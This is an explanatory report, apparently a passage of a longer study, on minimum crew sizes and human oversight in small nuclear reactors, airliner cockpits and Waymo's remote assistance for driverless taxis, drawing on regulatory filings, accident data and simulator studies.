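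The Code of Federal Regulations defines a senior operator as someone licensed both to work a reactor's controls and to direct other licensed operators. Applicants for an operator or senior operator licence must pass an NRC examination that includes a simulator test. Neither licence requires a degree, so the technical advisor brought a qualification that an extra senior operator might not have. Under the same regulations, both licences expire after six years.

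### Twelve reactors in one control room

NuScale designed a plant with up to 12 small reactors run from a single control room. The staffing table does not cover more than two reactors in one control room. A separate rule requires a licensed person at each reactor's controls, which would have meant 12 people, plus a senior operator to supervise them. In 2015, NuScale proposed six licensed operators in total and later reduced this to three.

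Each module in NuScale's original design produced only 50 megawatts of electricity, so a crew of three for 12 reactors is less extreme than it sounds next to the usual minimum of four for one. A conventional 1,000-megawatt reactor with a crew of four has one licensed operator for every 250 megawatts. NuScale's 600-megawatt plant would have one for every 46 megawatts with a crew of 13, and one for every 200 with a crew of three. The old rule would therefore have put small reactors at a large disadvantage in labour costs.

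NuScale argued that its reactors need very little operator action to stay safe. Their passive safety systems cool the fuel through natural processes such as gravity and convection. Operators don't have to do anything in design-basis events, the accidents that the plant must be built to withstand. The company identified only two important human actions, both for much rarer accidents in which several safety systems fail. One operator can perform either action from the control room. In the most urgent case the company analysed for its first tests, operators had about 90 minutes from the start of the accident to add water.

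### The task analysis

NuScale began with a task analysis, which listed what the crew must do, how long each task takes, how much time is available and what knowledge it requires. This produced the six-person crew of three operators and three senior operators. The senior operators were the shift manager, the control room supervisor and the technical advisor. In a transcript from the NRC's advisory committee, one member said that who does what was "quite confusing" to many of the members.

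To justify removing the advisor, NuScale reexamined the 32 tasks it had assigned to that post. It split some tasks into smaller ones, which added five, and deleted ten that were duplicates or no longer necessary. That left 27 tasks: 17 oversight tasks that the control room supervisor already shared, eight concerning the emergency plan and two administrative notifications. NuScale concluded that the supervisor and shift manager, who would be the same person in a crew of three, could take on all of them.

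A weakness in this reasoning is that a task analysis counts the advisor's assessment as overlap with the supervisor's, even though a second assessment may catch an error in the first. The NRC's staff accepted that a second senior operator, filling one of the two reactor operator posts, could provide the independent view instead. But one member of the three-person minimum crew may be elsewhere on the site. If that is the second senior operator, the supervisor has no senior colleague in the room and would have to wait or telephone for a second view.

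### The simulator tests

NuScale tested the six-person crew in August 2016 and the three-person crew in May 2019, in a simulator of the 12-module control room. In each test, two crews each worked through three scenarios. The designers chose conditions to create a heavy workload, such as automation failures and faults affecting several modules.

In one of the 2019 scenarios, a module leaked cooling water and nothing the crew did could prevent damage to its core. Another combined a severe accident in one module with trouble in a second. The third affected all the modules at once and required the crew to shut them down by hand, though without time pressure.

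Both three-person crews finished every task that had a time limit. The only unfinished task was an administrative one that a crew set aside to deal with a fault. Participants rated their workload on a NASA scale from 0 to 100, and the ratings averaged 18 for the supervisor, 21 for the first reactor operator and 13 for the second. The highest single rating was 80, from a supervisor in the scenario that the crew could not win. Participants averaged 97% on questions about the state of the plant.

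A rehearsal before the main test provided the more useful comparison, because the three-person crews ran the scenarios that six-person crews had faced in 2016. They again completed all the timed tasks in time, reported broadly similar workloads and had the same average score for awareness of the plant, 93%. Halving the crew made little measurable difference, but the 2019 participants had extensive training, including about 150 hours in the simulator, and used an improved version of the controls. NuScale also had not secured the old scenarios, although the NRC's staff thought it unlikely that anyone had read them.

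Six successful trials provide little evidence about rare failures. Even if the trials were independent, a crew that failed 39% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all six. The same two crews ran every trial, so they were not fully independent. The company also withheld the detailed scenarios as commercial secrets, so outsiders cannot easily judge how hard the scenarios were.

The tests also provide little evidence about boredom, because the participants knew that something was about to go wrong, whereas a real crew might wait years for a serious accident. If the average workload was only 13 to 21 in scenarios chosen to be demanding, an ordinary night shift would probably leave operators with very little to do. Bainbridge's concerns about vigilance and fading skills apply to such shifts, and a short simulator session cannot test them.

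### What the regulator asked for and approved

The NRC's staff watched recordings of the trials in 2020 and sent NuScale 15 questions. All three operators had been in the room for every trial, so the staff asked what would happen if the third operator was elsewhere on the site when an accident began. NuScale replied that the other two could start work, and that emergency planning tasks could wait until the third returned. The staff accepted this because one person could perform either of the important actions. They also asked whether it mattered that nobody on the shift would need a technical degree, and NuScale said it did not.

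In May 2021, the NRC's staff approved a minimum crew of one operator and two senior operators for up to 12 modules, with no technical advisor. Their decision relied on better training, the simple design, the lack of required operator actions and displays that showed at a glance whether a safety function was in trouble. The crew would also have time to call off-shift engineers. The staff did not accept that better training alone made the advisor unnecessary.

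The approval applies to a future plant only if the plant still needs no operator action in design-basis events and has only two important human actions that one person can easily recognise and perform. The plant must also keep the displays and the alarm system that link operators directly to the right procedures. If a larger or modified reactor no longer meets these conditions, its owner has to assess the staffing again. A plant's owner still needs an exemption from the ordinary rules to use the smaller crew.

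Running the whole site takes more than three people. NuScale assumed that a separate person would handle communications with outside agencies in an emergency, that the operators would not serve in the fire brigade, and that other staff would manage refuelling. Refuelling needs an additional senior operator.

These assumptions matter because emergencies create work outside the control room, and a control room simulator that leaves out the fire brigade would miss the added demand on staff. NRC's *Information Notice No. 91-77* (1991) warned plants about inadequate shift staffing after a hydrogen fire at the Maine Yankee nuclear plant. The crew had to staff the fire brigade while doing the other work the event required, even though a senior operator and others from another shift were immediately available.

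### Part 53

NuScale had to argue for an exception to a table written for large reactors. The NRC's newer framework, Part 53, has no such table. It took effect on 29 April 2026, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule Overview and Implications* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that applicants can still use the older licensing routes instead.

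Under Part 53, each applicant proposes a staffing plan, which the NRC must approve as part of the plant's licence. *Facility licensee requirements*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, then obliges the owner to maintain that crew. The number of staff now depends on the plant's design, but the law still fixes it for each plant once the plan is approved.

The framework divides plants according to whether safety depends on people. If it does, the plant needs individually licensed operators and senior operators, and must use human factors studies to show that its crew is sufficient. If the design can deal with accidents without human action, the plant can use "generally licensed" operators. They must complete approved training and pass an examination, but they do not have to apply to the NRC individually or meet its separate medical requirements. In its replies to public comments, NRC (2026)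 put the saving at about $2 million per plant.

The technical advisor role remains in a reduced form. Every staffing plan must explain how the crew can reach someone who knows the plant and has a technical degree or a professional engineer's licence. That person can be off site, in which case the NRC measures their response time by how long they take to answer a request for help. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked the NRC to drop the degree requirement. The NRC refused, arguing that a crew may face a situation that no procedure or training covers and need someone who understands the underlying science.

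An engineer on the telephone can help only if someone calls, and at Longford nobody did because nobody recognised the danger. The crew at Three Mile Island did not know it had misread the valve, so it might not have asked the right question. The original advisor was on site partly to notice such mistakes. The NRC says the new role has a different purpose, because it expects operators of these reactors to have few, if any, actions to take that matter much to safety.

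### Remote and unattended operation

Part 53 makes it possible for operators to work away from the reactor. The NRC says one operator may hold licences for comparable reactors at different sites if the same company holds the reactors' licences and employs the operator. A commenter pointed out that operators could be off site because the proposed rule did not specify where they had to be. The NRC responded by requiring all licensed operators to be able to shut down the reactor immediately from wherever they are.

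The NRC still has to approve each plant's staffing plan, so this is not a general approval of remote control rooms. It also does not appear to allow a reactor to run with nobody watching. Even where safety does not depend on people, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires enough operators to "continually monitor" fuelled reactors and maintain responsibility for the plant at all times. The rules for microreactors may yet differ. In the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the agency was working on a separate framework for them.

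### Whether more time makes up for fewer people

Several commenters on Part 53 objected to weaker requirements for operators. New York's state energy authority wanted generally licensed operators to hold the same kind of licence as other reactor operators and meet similar medical standards. It also complained that a different staffing plan for each plant would make the rules harder for states and the public to follow. A commenter from Hybrid Power Technologies wanted a manager with authority over all operations to be present on every shift. The NRC rejected the manager requirement as too restrictive, and told New York that operators with little effect on safety needed less oversight.

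The main reply to such objections is that passive safety gives a small crew time to act. If all 12 of NuScale's modules needed the same action within 90 minutes, a far worse case than the company expects, three operators working separately would have an average of about 22 minutes per module, and two would have 15. With a ten-minute limit, three operators would have two and a half minutes per module. A long deadline allows a higher fan-out because one person can deal with the machines in turn, even when a shared fault affects them all at once.

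The Nuclear Energy Institute suggested that a plant that could go 72 hours without human help should qualify for generally licensed operators. The NRC rejected any fixed time limit as arbitrary, because a reactor could be safe for 72 hours and still need human intervention afterwards. To qualify, the design must reach a safe final state without relying on people.

Extra time helps only if the crew uses it well. The operators at Three Mile Island had well over an hour before the core began to overheat, but they spent it acting on the wrong diagnosis and overrode the automatic system, which had correctly begun to cool the reactor. A plant that needs no operator action to stay safe may still be vulnerable if operators intervene wrongly.

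Part 53 partly addresses this problem. To use generally licensed operators, a plant needs robust protection against human error, through either the physics of the design or specially engineered safeguards. When a commenter suggested that digital controls should count too, the NRC said this would not meet the intent of the rule. Part 53 also requires displays to show directly whether a relief valve is open or closed, which the light at Three Mile Island did not show.

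The new framework, Part 53, nevertheless conflicts with Bainbridge's suggestion that the most successful automation may need the most operator training, because it sets lighter requirements for operators at the plants that depend on them least. Individually licensed operators must pass a full requalification examination at least every two years, while owners of the more automated plants can propose their own interval. That is reasonable if the reactor can manage every accident alone. If its designers have overlooked one, a small crew that may have had little practice will have to deal with it.

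## The airliner cockpit from three crew to two, and the proposal for one

An airliner, like a reactor, has a legal minimum crew. For decades, many large airliners flew with three people in the cockpit: two pilots (the captain and the first officer) and a flight engineer. Manufacturers then automated much of the engineer's work, and a crew of two pilots became the norm. Some manufacturers now want to let one pilot sleep during the cruise, the long middle part of a flight, while the other flies alone.

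### What the flight engineer did

The engineer usually sat behind the pilots at a side-facing panel and managed the engines, fuel, electrical power, hydraulics and cabin pressure. During a failure, the engineer could work on the fault while the pilots flew. The unions also valued having the engineer look out for other aircraft, catch the pilots' mistakes and shield them from calls from the cabin, according to the *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981).

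Boeing planned for the 757 and 767 to run and monitor their own systems and alert the pilots to faults. It believed this would be more reliable and accurate than a third crew member. The unions replied that much of the flight engineer's work would simply pass to the pilots, who would not always have the information in view. The dispute was hard to settle by measurement. Manufacturers relied mainly on task analysis, as NuScale later did, and Douglas, which made the DC-9-80, conceded that this method left out mental work. The DC-9-80's new guidance computers reduced the number of actions an observer could count, but the pilots still had to monitor the computers.

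Some smaller jets had flown with two pilots since the mid-1960s, but the change met strong resistance. United Airlines received its first 737 in 1968 and had to fly the type with three crew until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. In March 1981, President Reagan appointed a three-member task force and gave it 120 days to decide whether two people could safely fly the DC-9-80 and the next generation of jets. He appointed it after an agreement with the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) averted a walkout, The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981) reported.

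### The accident evidence

The task force examined 230 accidents involving scheduled American passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. It classified 74 as crew-related because investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
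| All accidents, per million hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

The task force found that only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and most of it came from turbulence injuries on the 747, which are weak evidence about the effect of crew size. Two-person crews have the lower crew-related rate per departure, and three-person crews have the lower rate per hour. These rates imply that flights averaged about 55 minutes with two-person crews and nearly twice that with three. Departures are probably the fairer measure, because most accidents happen near airports.

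The rates also imply only about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three. With so few accidents, the true rate per departure for two-person crews could have been anywhere from about half the three-person rate to nearly 40% above it. The aircraft also differed, since the three-person group included the largest long-haul jets. The 737 offered a better comparison because airlines flew it with both crew sizes, but the task force found no significant difference between crew sizes there either.

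The result depended on which accidents a study excluded. An earlier study by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, left out accidents that the crew could not have influenced and found a significantly lower accident rate for two-person crews. When the task force applied the FAA's criteria itself, it removed another 50 accidents, and the rate for two-person crews was slightly but not significantly higher.

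Reports of less serious incidents gave the unions some support. Two-person crews appeared significantly more likely to report straying from their assigned altitude. When three-person crews reported a near miss that they had noticed in time to take evasive action, the third person had seen the other aircraft first in 37% of cases. But crews filed these reports voluntarily, and the task force often had to infer the crew size. Three-person crews also reported more near misses per departure, which could mean that they had more or that the third person noticed more.

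In accidents, the third crew member was a poor check on the pilots. McLucas and colleagues cite a review of 17 approach and landing accidents, 12 of which involved three-person crews. The third person warned the pilot of a deviation from the flight path in only two of those 12. The review covered only accidents, so it excluded any flights on which a warning prevented one.

The task force concluded that the two groups had statistically indistinguishable safety records and that two-person crews were therefore "at least as safe". That does not follow, because the data could not rule out a moderate increase in risk. The unions had proposed testing each new aircraft in a simulator with both crew sizes, but the task force doubted that any practical experiment could isolate the effect of one extra person. It preferred to protect crews from distractions, for example by having cabin staff handle passengers'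 problems without involving the pilots.

Flying has since become safer with two pilots. The National Transportation Safety Board's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994) reports that American airlines' passenger death rate fell from 0.42 per million boardings in 1970–78 to 0.18 in 1986–88. Airlines could therefore remove the engineer and still improve safety overall, but these rates cannot show whether a third person would have prevented some of the remaining accidents, because aircraft, training and air traffic control changed over the same period. Comparing crew sizes also became harder as the remaining three-person crews increasingly flew older aircraft.

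### When the captain is wrong

In a two-pilot crew, one pilot flies and the other monitors, which includes reading out checklists, calling out heights and speeds, and challenging mistakes. Captains and first officers usually take turns at the controls, so each flies about half the time.

The Board's 1994 study covered 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which investigators had cited the crew's actions. The captain was flying in 30 of them. Captains usually steer on the ground and may choose to fly in bad weather, so the Board set aside 22 accidents where such circumstances might explain who was flying. The captain was flying in 13 of the remaining 15. If captains and first officers had been equally likely to be flying, there would be about a 1 in 270 chance of the captain flying in 13 or more of those 15.

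The Board identified 302 errors, of which 70 were failures to monitor or challenge someone else's error. First officers made 54 of these failures, which occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. In 53 cases, the unchallenged error was one the Board had already named as a cause of the accident.

Crews were much more likely to challenge some errors than others:

| Type of error | Number made | Number unchallenged | Share unchallenged |
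|---|---|---|---|
| Situational awareness, such as descending too early | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Tactical decisions, such as continuing a bad approach | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Handling the aircraft | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Procedures, such as missing a checklist | 73 | 11 | 15% |

These shares are minimums, because the records did not always show whether anyone had spoken up. Captains made 49 of the 51 tactical errors. The most common was a failure to act, such as not abandoning an unstable approach. A first officer can point to a written rule when a captain skips a checklist, but telling a captain to abandon a landing means questioning their judgement. There may also be no obvious moment to speak up, since the captain might be about to act anyway.

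In the hospital and plant cases, senior people were often absent, busy or mistaken. The cockpit accidents suggest that a senior person's authority can also discourage a colleague from correcting a mistake that both could see. This is the strongest evidence among these cases that seniority can get in the way of correcting failures, but it is indirect, because the Board could not tell whether first officers had noticed an error and kept quiet or had missed it.

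Another possible explanation is that captains may judge less well when they also have to fly. In a NASA simulator experiment that the Board cites, captains took longer to decide to shut down a failing engine when they were flying than when they were monitoring. If flying does impair the captain's judgement, it could be safer for the junior pilot to fly and the senior one to monitor. Only seven of the accidents happened with the first officer flying, too few for the Board to compare the two arrangements.

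Inexperience and unfamiliarity may also have kept first officers quiet. More than half were in their first year in the job. In 11 of the 15 accidents with records, the two pilots were on their first day together. By comparison, in ordinary schedules from two airlines, about 7% and 30% of crews would be on their first day together on a given day. In another NASA simulator study, crews who had recently flown together made fewer serious errors than crews who had not.

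### Training crews to speak up

Airlines responded with crew resource management, which trains crews to communicate, divide work and question one another's decisions. It teaches first officers to challenge captains, and captains to invite those challenges. FAA guidance from 1993 recommended an introductory course, regular simulator practice with feedback using video recordings, and reinforcement by instructors and managers in everyday flying.

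The NTSB wanted this training to be mandatory and more realistic. A pilot practising in a simulator may have nothing to challenge if the other pilot flies well. The Board suggested having the flying pilot make a deliberate mistake for the other to catch. It accepted that this might teach bad habits, but thought the practice was worth the risk. At the time, three of eight airlines in an ALPA survey did not give newly promoted first officers full simulated flights.

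Congress's audit agency, GAO, later reviewed 169 accidents at major airlines from 1983 to 1995. Pilots' performance contributed to about 30% of them, and in at least a third of those, the pilots had not followed the principles of crew resource management. In a 1994 crash in Charlotte that killed 37 people, the captain gave an incorrect order after the wind suddenly changed, and the first officer did not question it.

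These findings support the reason for the training more than its effectiveness. Crews who failed to question each other had accidents, but the findings don't show that a course would have made them speak up, and neither the Board nor GAO measured how many accidents the training prevents. The FAA's guidance cites research in which pilots' attitudes improved after the introductory course but tended to revert without further practice. This makes the case for repeated practice stronger than the case for a single course, although a change in attitude is weaker evidence than a change in behaviour during a real emergency.

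### One pilot awake during the cruise

Long flights often carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting. Under the proposal for "extended minimum-crew operations", two pilots could fly some of these flights by taking turns to sleep during the cruise. Both would be at the controls for take-off and landing. A more distant proposal, single-pilot operations, would have one pilot for the entire flight.

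Manufacturers argue that aircraft already fly themselves for most of the cruise and that better automation can support a lone pilot when something goes wrong. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, lists cockpit designs that reduce workload among the necessary safeguards. Other proposed safeguards include help from the ground, systems that detect an incapacitated pilot, automatic collision avoidance, and automatic descent if the cabin loses pressure. Pilots already fly alone for short periods when a colleague visits the toilet or takes a "controlled rest" of up to 45 minutes in the cockpit. Under the proposal, a pilot would fly alone for about two to two and a half hours at a time.

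EASA commissioned a study, led by the Dutch and German aerospace research centres, that included two simulator experiments, a pilot survey and reviews of earlier research. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, could not show that the proposal would be as safe as having two pilots in the cockpit.

One problem with having a single pilot is incapacitation. In an older simulator study that the researchers cite, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated. If a cabin crew member checked on a lone pilot every 15 minutes instead, the average delay would be seven and a half minutes. A confused pilot might also still answer routine questions normally, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew to make the checks. The researchers found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation,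 and expected pilots to reject intrusive ones.

Fatigue is a much more common kind of impairment. In one of the experiments, 80% of crews reported high fatigue while one pilot was at the controls, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Three in four European pilots reported such microsleeps in a survey by the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group, according to *ECA sieht kaum Fortschritte beim Ermüdungsmanagement der Airlines*. That figure is for flights with today's crews, where a second pilot is normally awake to notice.

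The resting pilot is not immediately useful as a backup either. Sleep inertia, the impaired thinking that follows waking, can last up to 35 minutes. Procedures can bar a newly woken pilot from taking part in decisions for a fixed time, but most participants in the simulator found this hard to follow. They thought it especially unrealistic when the sleeper was the captain. In an emergency, a captain who has just woken might therefore take charge while thinking less clearly than the junior pilot.

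If an aircraft suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a resting pilot would have only about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness in which to wake up, understand the situation, and find and put on an oxygen mask. In a small, less demanding test, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting, but that pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started.

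A lone pilot also has nobody to check their decisions. During a simulated medical emergency, one pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. Software could check some predictable tasks, but the study found no substitute for the full range of checks a colleague makes.

The Board's study covered only accidents, so it missed any flight that a first officer's challenge had saved. Its finding that the second pilot often failed to challenge the first is therefore weak evidence against this objection. If one pilot slept during the cruise, deference to rank would no longer be a problem, but the pilot flying would also lose the colleague who might speak up. While the captain slept, the first officer would spend hours without a captain to consult.

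Pilots' unions have an interest in keeping two pilots, as they did in keeping three, but independent research supports part of their case. ALPA cites studies in which two-person crews controlled the flight path better than reduced crews, and says two-person crews pick up gestures and other signs a machine may miss. Werfelman (2018) describes NASA research on several crew arrangements, which found that pilots' adaptability was key to recovering from abnormal conditions, even with only one pilot.

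The European study could not assess how well some planned systems would work because manufacturers did not give the researchers the details. EASA therefore based its conclusion on current cockpit designs, and it did not rule out that a better cockpit could make the arrangement safe.

EASA also required stronger proof than the American task force had in 1981. The task force accepted two-person crews because the accident record, over more than 19 million departures, showed no clear harm from them. EASA required evidence that the new arrangement would be as safe as the old one, and airlines have no comparable record of long periods with one pilot awake. Simulator trials are too few to substitute for that record, as with NuScale's small crews.

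Reducing crews may save less money than the dispute suggests. Rutten and colleagues expected new equipment and training costs but no clear economic benefit, assuming that legal limits on pilots' working hours stayed the same. The ITF, an international federation of transport unions, nevertheless calls reduced crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation" in its *Safety Starts With 2* campaign.

### The position in late 2026

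Large European airliners still need two pilots. EASA had postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 even before the study ended, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025). EASA now plans to develop "smart cockpit" technology, including systems that monitor pilots' alertness, for use with two pilots first. This would let airlines gather evidence about the systems while a second pilot is still there in case they fail. AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) attributes the pause partly to union opposition and predicts that Airbus will continue its research.

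In September 2026, EASA was moving towards specific requirements for AI in aviation, including in the cockpit (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). In the same month, the FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets, which are much smaller than airliners. The decision affected about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). It followed fatal accidents and widespread violations of the exemption's conditions, according to the German report *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026).

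## Remote assistance for driverless taxis

Nobody in a driverless taxi can take over the controls. When the software cannot interpret a situation, such as an unusual road closure, it sends a request to a person in an operations centre, who may be in another country. The industry calls this remote assistance. One assistant serves many cars, so the ratio of vehicles to supervisors is far higher than in a cockpit. The best-documented example is Waymo, a large American robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet.

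### Advice and remote driving

A remote assistant only supplies information or suggests a path while the car's software continues to drive, whereas a remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates in real time. Much of the public detail about remote assistance comes from letters that seven companies sent to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts in February and March 2026. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares the assistants for Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers.

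When a Waymo car sends a question, the system assigns it to an available agent certified for that type of request. The agent answers or suggests a path, then returns to a pool to wait for the next car. The car's software checks any suggestion against current conditions and can reject it. In its letter to Markey, Waymo said an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car usually resolves the question before the agent replies.

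Waymo's agents do not watch the cars between requests, which largely avoids the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described. But they start each request without knowing what has just happened, and have only seconds to understand an intersection they may never have seen.

Tesla also allows remote driving as a last resort. Its operators can take control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph, so that it doesn't have to wait in a dangerous place for someone to arrive. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but said in February that it had used the tool only in training. Each remotely driven car needs its own operator, so remote driving would be a slow way to clear a street full of stalled taxis.

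### How many cars each agent covers

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is roughly 43 vehicles per agent.

The number of cars on the road per agent is lower, because some of the fleet is always charging, being cleaned or repaired, or waiting in a depot. Waymo's cars were driving about four million miles a week. If they averaged 15 mph, about 1,600 would be on the road at a typical moment, or 23 per agent. The ratio would be closer to 43 at the busiest times, unless Waymo then brought in more agents.

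Whether an agent can comfortably handle 23 cars depends on how often the cars need help. If each request took an agent 30 seconds and agents were busy 70% of the time, each car could send a request about once every 16 minutes. Waymo keeps the actual frequency confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how close its agents are to that limit on an ordinary day.

The fleet has also grown since February. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reported a later recall of 3,871 vehicles, which covered only one generation of Waymo's driving system. With 70 agents on duty, each would cover at least 55 vehicles, but Waymo may have added agents. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) put the company's September rides in California alone at about 357,000 a week, not far below the 400,000 it had reported for the whole country in February. Waymo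 says its cars now send fewer requests per mile, so a rising ratio of vehicles to agents is not necessarily dangerous.

### The senior team and the agents abroad

Waymo's most experienced agents form a senior tier called the Event Response Team. They respond to collisions, deal with passengers and police, arrange towing and collect information for regulators. After a Waymo car hit a pupil in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The NTSB did not say whether the agent belonged to the senior team, which handles this kind of work.

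In a hospital or a chemical plant, junior staff often have to recognise when a problem needs someone senior. Waymo's system instead assigns requests by type. This works well when the type indicates how serious the problem is, as with a collision, but less well when a routine question has serious consequences.

The whole senior team is in the United States, but about half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines, where contractors help oversee them. These agents need a Philippine driving licence, a clean driving record and good English, and Waymo trains them in local American road rules. Markey objects that a foreign licence does not show that an agent knows American traffic law, and that the distance adds delay and security risks.

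The delay is the weakest of these objections. The one-way delay between a car and an agent is typically 250 milliseconds if the agent is abroad and 150 if the agent is in the United States. That extra tenth of a second matters little when the agent needs several seconds to answer and the car is still driving itself. The objection about road rules is more serious, because agents sometimes have to interpret signs and signals. Comparing error rates between the two groups would help to settle it, but Waymo treats its detailed incident records as confidential.

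### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But before crossing, a car might send an agent a request for confirmation and wait for the answer.

Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service:

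| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | Traffic lights begin to fail, but Waymo's cars have no notable trouble |
| 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above normal and agents take longer to answer |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

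Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. At most 829 cars could have stalled, though some accounts counted stops as cars and reported more than 1,500. Waymo pointed out that the total included stops caused by ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

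According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If every crossing had required a one-minute confirmation from an agent, the total would have been about 117 hours of work, enough to keep 11 agents busy from noon to 11 p.m. If Waymo had about 70 agents on duty, as it did two months later, that would have looked ample on average. But if half the requests had come in the hour after 5 p.m., they would have needed 58 agents working nonstop, while cars in other cities still needed help. Waymo has not published the real number of requests.

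The backlog could also create new requests, which does not happen in a simple queue. A taxi that waits at an intersection blocks the cars behind it, including other taxis, which may then need help too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noted that some Waymo cars were blocking others. Agents might therefore have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately. Smith had seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, but he was speculating about whether Waymo had this problem.

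The surge also affected Waymo's telephone line. City dispatchers called 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Eventually the mayor contacted Waymo's chief executive. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

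Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars had trouble, but by Waymo's own timeline, it took almost an hour to do so. Stopping earlier would have prevented new trips from adding to the queue, though the cars already on the road would still have needed somewhere to park.

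### Waymo's fix and the city hearing

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests, much as chemical plants suppress secondary alarms. It can now mark an area as having a blackout, which gives the cars more information and lets them cross dark intersections with fewer confirmations. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert, so managers can act sooner.

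One drawback is that Waymo now relies more on the car's automated decisions, even though it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution. The blackout setting would not reduce requests with other causes, such as a flood. An earthquake could be even harder to handle, since it might cut the communications that remote agents depend on.

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, described a more general safeguard in its letter to Markey. The company said it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, adds more, moves work to another centre or makes fewer taxis available. Reducing the number of taxis works whatever the cause of the surge, if the company does it before the cars get stuck. Aurora said that a truck whose request goes unanswered will pull safely off the road, which makes a slow response less dangerous. Waymo's cars can also pull over, but in San Francisco some stayed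 at the intersections while they waited for confirmation.

San Francisco's elected city supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing on 2 March 2026. The company apologised and said it had improved its staffing for major incidents, but could not say how many people it had added. Chinmay Jain, a product director, said Waymo analyses demand and can add agents to match, and that the agents' location "had no implications" for the blackout. According to SFCTA, Waymo also declined to give the ratio of agents to cars in operation or to say how long stalled vehicles had blocked traffic.

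Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, later told KQED that Waymo's support was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster (*Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). The evidence seems to support her view, since the cars had coped with dark traffic signals for about five hours before too many needed a response at the same time.

### When the remote agent is wrong

Three weeks after the blackout, a Waymo agent gave a prompt but incorrect answer. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. Texas law requires traffic to stop, and an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to do so, according to the US accident investigation board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026).

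The car then sent an agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the agent replied. The Board has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account does not explain the agent's mistake.

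The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reported that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, before Waymo recalled its software in December. In the January case, however, the car initially responded correctly, and a person's answer led it to make the error. The operators at Three Mile Island likewise overrode an automatic system that had responded correctly.

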